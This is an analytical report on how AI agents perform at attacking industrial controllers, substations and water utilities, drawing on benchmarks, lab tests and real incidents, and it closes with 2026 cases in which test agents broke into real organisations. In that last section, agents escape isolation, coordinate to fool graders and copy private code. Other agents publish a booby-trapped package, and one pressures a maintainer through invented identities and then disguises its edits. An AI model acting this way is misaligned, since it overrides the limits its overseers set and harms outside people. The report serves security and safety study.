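With the four linked tanks, raising the level in one tank tended to change the levels in the others, and many agents never caused even a brief disturbance of the right kind. With the heater and the heated tank, agents usually caused the disturbance but could not sustain it.

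Agents with more information about the process were better at sustaining a harmful condition. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the agents more readings from inside the process, the state of the control program and summaries of recent changes. They compared 90 of these runs with 90 matching runs from the main test. The agents were no better at finding or reading the controller, but they sustained the harmful condition in 64.0% of the runs where they had changed a relevant value, up from 44.2%. Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed plant data should not automatically come with permission to change settings.

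These results weaken LeCun's objection, at least for simple processes. The agents did not need a good model of the plant in advance, because they could change something, watch the readings and correct their guesses. The readings served as the kind of outside check that Kambhampati says language models need.

The tests also suggest that attackers' ignorance of a particular plant may protect it less than it used to. In PLCBench, agents learned much of what they needed to know about a particular controller during the attack. Help Net Security reported Kaspersky's worry that industrial firms are making this worse by asking public AI models for help with their plants, so that knowledge useful to attackers builds up in those models.

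### One model far ahead of the rest

| Model | Successful runs, of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, of 16 | Combinations with three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 accounted for half of the successes. The second barrier rarely stopped it. It sustained the harmful condition in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. In eight of its ten failures, it never changed a relevant value. It did worst on the Mitsubishi controller, where it succeeded in 6 of 12 runs.

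The ranking reflects both skill and willingness to take part, because refusals counted as failures. The low scores are also limited reassurance about today's best models, because the test did not include OpenAI's newer Astra models. Nobody appears to have published PLCBench results for them, but they are unlikely to do worse than GPT 5.5.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly. Most ARTEX users chose Flash models from the same company, so the models that attackers are known to favour may, for now, be much less able to manipulate a controller than to break into an office network.

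Even GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only 9 of the 16 combinations. This inconsistency would matter less to an attacker with access to many similar sites than to one with a single chance at a particular plant.

### What counted as harm

The tests counted some conditions as harmful that were not disasters, such as keeping a tank 85% full for half a minute. The researchers chose conditions that their control programs should have prevented but did not. In the single tank, for example, emergency draining starts at 90%, but 85% counted as harmful. The heater trips above 135°C, but the harmful condition starts above 130°C. An agent could therefore succeed by keeping the process just below the point that triggers the emergency response.

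Real plants can have similar gaps, and engineers could use such tests to find them. But the result mainly concerns the third link in the chain from plan to disaster, changing what equipment does. It is weak evidence about the fourth, because the protective logic ran inside the controller under attack and the agent had no separate protection system to defeat. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test equipment damage, plant-wide effects or the response of human operators.

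### Booz Allen's model factory

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that works largely for the government, tested more of the steps between network access and the machinery. The test, reported in October 2026 in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, took place in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which ranges of network addresses they could explore, but gave them no engineering documents or advice about industrial systems.

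The models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen had set. For the last objective, they found the robotic arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

The models also recovered from mistakes. One model, trying to change what operators saw on their screens, first edited the wrong version of the display software. When nothing changed, it looked for the reason and eventually took over the screens. It then found that a single SCADA gateway was already connected to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Real plants often have such central connections because they make operators' work easier, and an intruder who reaches one may not need to break into each controller.

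Firewalls, separate network zones and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often got around these defenses. One controller also rejected a stop command at first, and in one run a setting on a motor blocked a remote attempt to start it. The models mostly did things a skilled engineer could have done, but faster and without needing several specialists.

For safety, a person had to approve each action before anything physical happened, so the test did not measure a fully autonomous attack. The person may have caught errors that a model working alone would have carried out. The result of eight objectives out of eight also can't be compared with PLCBench's 31% success rate, because it doesn't account for how many attempts each objective took.

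Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems and three laboratories for this kind of work. The demonstration still shows that at least one set of models could get from an outer network to moving machinery in a realistic laboratory. How often they would do so elsewhere is unknown.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives some further support for the claim about speed. It describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could find weaknesses first. Anthropic says this took far less time than it otherwise would have, though it was promoting its own model.

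### Substations

Substations change the voltage of electricity and connect or disconnect power lines. In a digital substation, networked devices do much of the measuring, switching and protection. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks based on such equipment. The models read configuration files in 30 tasks, analysed recorded network traffic in 30, and worked with a live simulated device in 21.

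The models were much better at reading configuration files than at operating a live device. Using ordinary command-line tools, GPT-5.1 scored 95.7% on the files but 60.1% on the device, where the other four models scored between 25.5% and 48.3%. The models often tried to change read-only values.

The researchers then gave the models tools that turned the complicated industrial protocols into simple functions. GPT-5.1's score on the live device rose to 98.1%, and the other models' scores rose to between 57.2% and 82.6%. The overall averages in the paper's text are about six or seven percentage points below those implied by its table, so small differences between models mean little. Still, every model scored higher on the live device with the tools.

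A lack of such tools may not hold attackers back for long. One person can write them for everyone, as the developer of ARTEX did for ordinary network attacks. A strong enough model may also be able to write its own. GPT 5.5 largely managed without special tools in PLCBench, and the Astra models built or repaired the tools they needed on Zero Energy.

CritBench is easier in one important way, because an agent only has to get the simulated device to record a circuit breaker as open. The test doesn't simulate the grid behind the breaker, so it can't show whether customers would lose power or another line would take over the load. These tasks end at the equivalent of PLCBench's fourth stage, which nearly every agent that could read data also reached.

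### A destroyed controller

In September 2026, the security company Forescout ran a technically harder test. Its researchers already had a program that exploited a flaw in one controller from the German company WAGO. They asked Claude to adapt the program to a similar controller, without the source code or the usual tools for watching what happened inside the device.

Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of help. It spent much of its time on false leads, and a researcher had to steer it away from them and help it interpret the controller's software. The final stage took 8 hours 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Once the attack worked, Claude produced two variations in 12 minutes, both of which only made the controller send test messages.

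The researchers next asked for a program that would give them lasting control of the device. One of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the controller instead. Forescout concedes that its researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without disabling the controller.

Forescout sells security products and uses its report to recommend its own framework for automated defence, but these findings don't make AI look especially powerful. One limitation is that the experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and newer models might need less help. Another is that it tested a difficult route that most attackers can avoid. Booz Allen's models, for example, reached the machinery mostly through the equipment's ordinary functions.

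The destroyed controller matters more than the cost, because controllers have few of the safeguards that let an agent recover from a mistake on an ordinary computer. Here a single bad test ended the experiment. That would be a failure for someone who wanted to control a process precisely, but perhaps not for someone who only wanted to stop it. Forescout thinks an agent with legitimate access making a similar mistake is a more immediate danger than an agent deciding to attack a controller.

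### Plans on paper

Frenos tested ten models on planning alone, without having them operate a controller. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told each model about the target, its starting access, the actions available and the goal. The model then had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and a simulation checked whether the sequence would work. The test resembles Kambhampati's planning puzzles, which also give the model a list of permitted actions. In PLCBench, by contrast, the first major obstacle was finding out how to act at all.

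According to Yeni Şafak, the test consisted of 16,980 trials: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulator runs.

Scores varied surprisingly widely across the models that Frenos rated as frontier, meaning among the most capable. The three models that succeeded in about 90% of attempts all had this rating, but three others with the same rating succeeded in only 17.9%, 18.8% and 31.9%, below the best foreign open-weight model. Without the models' names, outsiders can only guess why.

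Refusals are one plausible explanation for the low scores. Zhou and colleagues counted a refusal as a failed run, and Frenos may have done the same. Refusals could also explain why an open-weight model beat three leading ones, since it may have had weaker safeguards. If so, the low scores reflect how well some developers' safeguards worked in the test, and someone who got around them might find those models almost as useful as the top three.

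Small differences in skill could also produce a large gap. If a plan needs 20 correct decisions in a row, a model that gets 99.5% of decisions right will complete about 90% of plans, one that gets 94.5% right about 32%, and one that gets 92% right about 19%. This would explain low scores fairly well, but not why six leading models fall into two groups with nothing in between.

The set-up may have suited some models better than others. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said that it was relatively simple and that a better one could have improved the results (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). A model with a good plan could score badly if it didn't give its answer in the expected form. Refusals or a problem with the set-up seem more likely explanations than a difference in planning ability alone, but GPT 5.5's large lead in PLCBench shows that two well-known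 models can differ greatly in practice.

Frenos also distinguishes between finding a valid route at least once and finding it consistently. If a model produces one good plan in ten attempts, a person without a simulator may not know which plan to use. An experienced attacker could probably discard the worst plans, but a beginner would benefit less.

Frenos (2026) describes its main product as AI-driven simulated attacks on industrial networks, so the company benefits if customers believe that attackers can plan in the same way. However, the company said that its test does not show AI choosing a target or carrying out an attack without human direction.

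### The Mexican water utility

The best-documented real attempt to reach a water utility's controls using commercial language models took place in Mexico. An unidentified attacker broke into several government organisations, including a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* dates the attack on the utility to between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos published its analysis on 6 May.

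Dragos examined 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing and improving the tools. OpenAI's models analysed the data the attacker had collected and produced text in Spanish. OpenAI said the attacker had used GPT-4.1, an older model, to analyse and summarise material, and that it had banned the accounts involved.

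The attacker appeared to have no previous experience with industrial systems and had not been looking for one. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the water system's controls and flagged the server as a potentially critical target, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. It then studied the supplier's documentation and helped the attacker try to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had entered the control systems.

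This supports Hultquist's argument that obscurity protects industrial equipment less than it once did. The attacker might otherwise have passed over an unfamiliar server, but could use a model to find out what it was for. A person was already using Claude to break into the network, so the AI system did not start the attack by itself.

Dragos reported that the AI had sped up the work but had not invented any new way of attacking industrial systems. The company has an interest in the case. Its *Frontier AI in OT Defense* uses the case to promote a presentation by its chief executive, Robert Lee, which also draws on private work with AI developers. But Dragos did not claim that the attacker had come close to cutting off the water. The attack failed at the login, so it doesn't show what Claude would have done with the pumps.

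### Operators, time and the missing connection

None of these tests included plant operators who could notice a problem and take over. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions to reach the goal, and in some of those actions the agent changed a running process to see what would happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each action had a 2% chance of alerting an operator who then shut the agent out. About 46% of 38-action attempts would finish without being shut out. At 5%, about 14% would. The real chance of discovery would vary greatly. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse data without necessarily setting off alerts, but a pump that starts at the wrong time is harder to overlook.

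The simulated processes also moved quickly. With its inlet open and its drain closed, PLCBench's single tank fills from 50% to 85% in about eight seconds, while large tanks in real waterworks may take hours. An agent experimenting on a real tank would have to wait much longer to learn whether a change had worked, and the operators would have more time to notice it. But an unnoticed agent could keep trying for far longer than PLCBench's one-hour limit.

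The tests also leave out independent protection systems like those in real plants. The models in Booz Allen's test found a protective relay, a device that disconnects equipment after an electrical fault, and one model identified a possible way to take control of it under certain conditions. This is more worrying than moving a robotic arm, because the relay is supposed to limit damage. But the account of the test does not describe the model disabling the relay during a fault.

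Most of the evidence covers only part of the path from an office network to a machine. AISI's Zero Energy range ends when the agent obtains an administrator's password, while PLCBench begins when the agent can already reach a controller. The Mexican attack failed between those two points. Cooling Tower connects office and industrial networks, but it is a simulation with no defenders. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack, much shorter than the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Booz Allen's test covers the most of this path on real equipment, though a person approved the physical actions.

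## From one damaged machine to large-scale damage

No known cyberattack has caused enough physical harm to reach even California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Attackers have broken machines and cut off electricity, but the effects have been limited to a few sites or ended within days. As far as anyone knows, most of these attacks did not use AI. They are still the best evidence about the last steps toward large-scale damage, because an AI agent would face the same valves, protection systems and repair crews that human attackers do.

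The record has gaps. Companies rarely publicise attacks, and states may be keeping their most damaging tools for a war.

### From Stuxnet to Poland

| Attack | Known preparation | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iranian uranium enrichment plant, discovered 2010 | Several years, reportedly with tests on replica centrifuges | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges broken | Months |
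| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Length unknown; detailed knowledge of the process | "Massive" damage after a blast furnace could not shut down normally | Never published |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | At least six months inside the networks | About 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours; months for full remote control |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Weeks or months inside the network, and purpose-built malware | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity demand cut off | About an hour |
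| Triton, Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Up to three years after first access | Two automatic shutdowns; no known damage | No figure from the owner |
| Poland's energy sector, December 2025 | Signs of intruders from March at the largest plant | One steam turbine stopped; about 30 wind and solar farms lost remote control | Short outage at the turbine; no loss of heating |

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the clearest case of malware used to wreck many machines. Its makers knew exactly which equipment they wanted to damage and how it behaved. Even so, most of the plant's centrifuges survived, and Iran replaced the broken ones and went on enriching uranium. The German case may have involved more expensive damage, but the government agency that reported it never named the mill, so outsiders can learn little from it.

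After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews restored power by driving to substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. Dragos later concluded that the attackers who cut the power in 2016 had also tried to disable protective devices, so that equipment might be damaged when operators restored power. That part of the attack failed because of a coding error. If it had worked, the outage might have lasted weeks or months instead of about an hour.

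The attackers behind Triton targeted the protection system itself. Their malware caused a fault in the safety controllers, which shut the plant down, as designed. The shutdowns led to the discovery of the intruders. The group had tried to complete the fourth link at a plant where a failure could have killed people, and did not succeed despite years of access.

The Polish attack was on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cyber-response team, the attackers' only aim was destruction. They ruined controllers that let grid operators supervise the wind and solar farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped. At a large plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, security software halted a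 data-destroying program that had already started on more than 100 computers.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that the attackers had also reached a smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. They shut down its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. The operators reacted quickly, and nobody lost heating.

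Nobody has produced evidence of AI use in the five older attacks, all of which predate today's language models. The evidence from Poland is slight, and none of it concerns the attacks on energy sites. The same attackers also hit a manufacturing company that day, and CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function of the program they used there to destroy files. The function contained nonsensical comments and differed in style from the rest of the program. It was apparently meant to work faster than overwriting whole files, but it was much slower.

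### The attacks of 2026

In late July 2026, attackers started locking staff out of internet-connected PLCs at US water utilities. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes incidents in at least seven states, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. By mid-August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

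Attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and one treatment plant there went offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Some utilities had to run equipment by hand for longer, and TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) quotes CISA on "sustained manual operations". Some also told residents to boil their water, because low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. A Minnesota police memo described contamination as a likely aim of the attack, but officials had reported none by the end of July, according to Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (2026). Little is known about how the attackers prepared, but their method was simple. Many experts suspect Iran, though US officials had not formally blamed it by 19 August, when Reuters'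 *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* appeared.

The evidence that AI helped with the water attacks is weak. Sabin linked them to the AI-written program for Siemens controllers that US agencies warned about in August. But the FBI and EPA had seen the lockouts only on Rockwell controllers, and their notice doesn't mention AI. The evidence of AI use is much stronger for the Siemens campaign, but *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes no confirmed destructive attacks.

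Suspected Iranian hackers also shut down a British power plant for four days in July, according to a Telegraph report relayed in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The site was a small gas generator, according to ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant*. A government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". It is unknown what preparation the attack took or why the plant stayed off for four days. The owner may have had to repair something or kept the plant off as a precaution. In October, Help Net Security reported that nobody had publicly attributed either this attack or the water attacks to AI.

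On 12 October, shop managers in France found their freezers heating the food. Attackers had switched refrigeration equipment into long defrosting cycles, disrupting about 700 stores, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges to 50C; causing fires, food losses* (2026) reported that fridges at about 150 stores belonging to one group stayed at 50°C for six hours. One manager in Normandy had his equipment working again later that day.

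The cyberattack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets also started fires, according to Paris prosecutors cited in AFP's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). How the attackers prepared is unknown, and there is no public evidence that they used AI. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* quotes a French security engineer as saying that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this".

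### Why the damage stayed small

Stopping a machine takes much less knowledge than breaking it. The attackers in France needed only a function the fridges already had. To destroy centrifuges, Stuxnet's makers had to understand how that particular machine fails. Few groups have had both that knowledge and a reason to use it.

Protection systems and the machinery itself limit the damage further. A pump can produce only so much pressure, whatever its controller commands, and an overflow pipe works without a computer. These limits vary from site to site. According to Mondaq, CISA has described other attacks on PLCs in which the intruders disabled shutdown and alarm functions. A plant that relies on one controller for both normal operation and protection could lose both at once.

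People on site can often take over. The FBI and EPA found that the effect on a water utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual operation. That requires enough staff who still know how to run the plant by hand, and it gets harder as utilities automate and cut jobs. Recovery also depends on spare parts. Iran could replace its centrifuges because it made them itself, while a utility with one old controller and no spare may wait weeks for another.

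The wider system usually has some slack too. In early September 2026, saboteurs attacked a substation near Cologne and disconnected five generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). That is about the output of four large nuclear reactors, yet the electricity supply remained stable. An attack on a small gas generator therefore had almost no chance of causing a blackout.

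Some attackers may also have limited the damage on purpose. A government that wants to send a warning may choose a small target and stop early, so the modest effects do not prove that nobody could have done more.

### How many incidents make $1 billion

Some stores hit by the French attack reported their losses, which allows a rough calculation. The Normandy manager threw away €3,000 worth of food, which The Business Times converts to $3,370. Two supermarkets in Haguenau, in Alsace, lost goods worth €270,000 between them, according to ČT24's *Desítkám francouzských supermarketů přestaly kvůli kyberútokům fungovat mrazáky*. Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* reported that the owner of Intermarché, a chain with about 300 affected stores, expected losses of several million euros. The table uses €5 million for "several million".

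| Basis for the estimate | Loss per store | Stores needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Normandy store | $3,370 | About 297,000 |
| Intermarché's owner, average over 300 stores | $18,700 | About 53,000 |
| Haguenau, average of two stores | $152,000 | About 6,600 |

If all 700 stores had lost as much as the two in Haguenau, the total would have been about $106 million, roughly a tenth of California's threshold. Reaching $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold, would take 200 times as many stores as the table shows, which is about 1.3 million even at the Haguenau rate.

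Lost business adds up much faster than spoiled food. A 2025 cyberattack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer cut its operating profit by an estimated £300 million, or about $400 million. Three attacks of that size would cause more than $1 billion in losses, even if they damaged no equipment.

Multiplying the cost of a typical incident also leaves out the rare sites where the failure of one machine can cause large-scale damage. In 2009, a turbine at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Russia broke loose after long wear and vibration, and water flooded the turbine hall. The accident killed 75 people. Officials put the cost of rebuilding at more than $1 billion, and repairs lasted until 2014. No hacker was involved, but the accident passed both parts of California's threshold. An attacker would have to find a similar site and get past its protections.

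### When incidents add up faster

Multiplying the loss from one incident by the number of incidents gives the right total only if each loss is the same no matter how many other incidents happen. This isn't the case when damaged sites have to wait for the same repair crews. If *n* sites fail together and crews can repair *r* of them a day, the last site waits *n*/*r* days and the average site waits about half as long. Together the sites lose about *n*²/(2*r*) days of operation, so doubling the number of sites quadruples the loss.

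In an invented example where each failed site loses $10,000 a day and crews can repair ten sites a day, about 1,400 simultaneous failures would cost $1 billion, and the last site would wait 141 days. If every site could recover by itself in one day, it would take 100,000 failures to cause the same loss. The example probably overstates the losses from waiting for repairs, because operators would borrow crews, work by hand and repair the most important sites first. The French stores were less dependent on repair crews, since many could restart their own equipment.

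An attack can reach many sites at once if they use the same equipment or contractor, or have made the same mistake. The FBI and EPA warned that similar set-ups provided by outside companies may have let the water attackers repeat their successes from one customer to the next. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant came in through a badly configured private mobile network, a kind of connection meant to keep equipment off the public internet. CERT Polska found that the same configuration was common in Poland. Nine days before CERT Polska published its report, the FBI and EPA had listed private mobile networks among the ways to isolate equipment. That advice may still be sound, but if thousands of sites install a protection in the same way, it can fail at all of them for the same reason.

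A computer attack has already caused losses on this scale by spreading through one supplier's software. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and did about $10 billion in damage, according to the US government. It destroyed data and interrupted business but did little direct damage to machinery.

Power grids can spread a failure without any further action by the attacker. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, though investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Voltage rose too high and generators disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage even higher. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts, roughly 60% of its demand at the time, in about five seconds.

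Spain's main employers' association estimated the cost of the blackout at €1.6 billion, or about $1.8 billion. Most of that was lost output rather than physical damage, and news reports linked fewer than a dozen deaths to the blackout. Power returned within about 16 hours because the generators had switched themselves off before they could be damaged. A cascade can therefore cause a billion-dollar loss in an afternoon while the protection system saves most of the equipment. A cascade also requires the grid to be in a vulnerable state, which is hard for an outsider to predict. The loss of 4,200 megawatts near Cologne did not start one.

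Longer outages in severe weather kill far more people. During a freeze in Texas in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths, or about one for every 18,000 customers. At the same rate, if the large Polish plant's half a million customers lost heating for a long time, about 27 people would die and others would be injured, which comes close to California's threshold. The comparison is crude, since Polish homes are better prepared for cold and many people could have used electric heaters. The attackers tried to destroy the plant's data rather than its boilers, so the heating might have continued even if they had succeeded.

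The most worrying possibility for a grid is damage to equipment that nobody can replace quickly. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used digital commands to wreck a 27-ton generator. But they were attacking their own machine under conditions they had arranged, and protective equipment can prevent that kind of damage. No known cyberattack has destroyed large transformers across a grid.

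### Which limits AI loosens

The PLCBench tests suggest that AI helps attackers most with expertise. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that in the past, attackers might have had to buy a controller or study its manuals before attacking it. Agents could give smaller groups some of the knowledge that Stuxnet's makers spent years acquiring, at least for simple equipment.

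AI also supplies labour that can work on many sites in parallel. If one team needs six months to prepare an attack on one site, preparing attacks on 100 sites takes 50 team-years. Differences between plants have protected them partly because attackers had to prepare for each one separately. Agents that can tailor an attack to each plant would weaken that protection, which sceptics rely on when they argue that attacking many sites is much harder than attacking one.

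In the Polish attack, the attackers seem to have partly automated the destruction at the farms. When an attempt failed on one device, they did not continue to the next ones in that part of the network. An AI agent might have tried something else and ruined more controllers, and it might also have found a way to stop the farms from generating. According to CERT Polska's analysis, though, the grid would still have been stable.

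Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, is more pessimistic. Greig quotes him as saying that scouting, as in the Siemens campaign, is half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". He sells security testing, but he is right about attacks that only need to switch something off or lock people out, as the water utilities found. Triton's makers, by contrast, had years of access and still set off the shutdown they were trying to prevent. For an attacker who wants to wreck protected equipment, the second half may be harder than the scouting.

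More AI agents won't make a large tank fill faster, hold a mechanical valve shut or stop a technician from disconnecting a controller. They also won't cause a shortage of transformers or a week of freezing weather. Repair crews and local staff are a less reliable limit on damage, because AI could help an attacker hit more sites than they can handle. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find which controllers an attacker has altered, but many repairs still require someone to travel to the site with a spare part.

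## Harmful actions that nobody asked for

In the attacks described so far, people chose the target and could decide to stop. An AI system that oversteps its instructions can be dangerous even when everyone directing it means well. In 2026, while trying to pass tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

Most of what is known comes from the testers: a technical report by OpenAI, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and an incident report by AISI. All three organizations had reasons to present themselves well. METR, an outside organization, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but OpenAI limited the investigation's scope and could remove confidential details.

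| Incident | Task | Safeguards in force | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Attack a program through one specified flaw | Isolation from the internet, which the agents got around; hacking filters off | Agents ran code on 41 production workers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories |
| Three organisations, from April | Find hidden text in a fictional company's network | Safety training; usual filters and monitoring off; internet open by mistake | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of one company's data, and a malicious program on 15 systems |
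| AISI, July | Solve a cyber range | Hacking filters off; internet open on purpose | None found |
| German wiki, reported in September | Timed web research | Read-only internet access, which the agents got around | About 18,000 unwanted posts |

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 7 July OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag hacking test. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden "flag". About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest apparently ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

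Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents should have had no contact, but they shared a service that supplied software packages, and on 8 July they started leaving notes in it. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

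Within hours, the AI models had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They expected another model to read the record of their actions and fail any that had not used the specified flaw, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the models could have cheated successfully as soon as they could calculate the flags.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet. The next day other agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. It had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The system classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.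 METR did not check these classifications closely and warns that the two motives overlap. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using the package service as a message board, but saw no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI then fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

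### Claude and the three organisations

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In each case, Claude's instructions wrongly described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the environment.

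The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. It had noted that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's network.
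- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. That pattern also depends on which models happened to encounter which mistakes.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

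In July AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These numbers are a poor guide to how often each model would take such actions elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

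In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but thinks several attempts narrowly failed because people were alert. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or to leave outsiders alone, and AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that the people were real.

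AISI stopped the activity three days after it began. OpenAI took about nine days to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest cases. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying that detection after an incident will not be enough. This is especially true of machinery, because an operator may be unable to undo the damage once someone notices it.

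### Subgoals, persistence and coordination

These incidents are in some ways better evidence of planning than most tests, because nobody had designed a solution for the agents to find. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account with the registry, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. When those failed too, it went back a step, found a free email provider that worked and opened the account. Mythos 5 broke its goal into smaller ones and changed its approach when an attempt failed, and Anthropic had suggested none of the steps.

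The agents that attacked Hugging Face also divided up work. One acted as a coordinator and split the problem of fooling the scorer into three parts: replacing the target program with an easier one, altering the record of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading. It sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Agents reserved shared resources, vetoed one another's plans and later signed some messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others.

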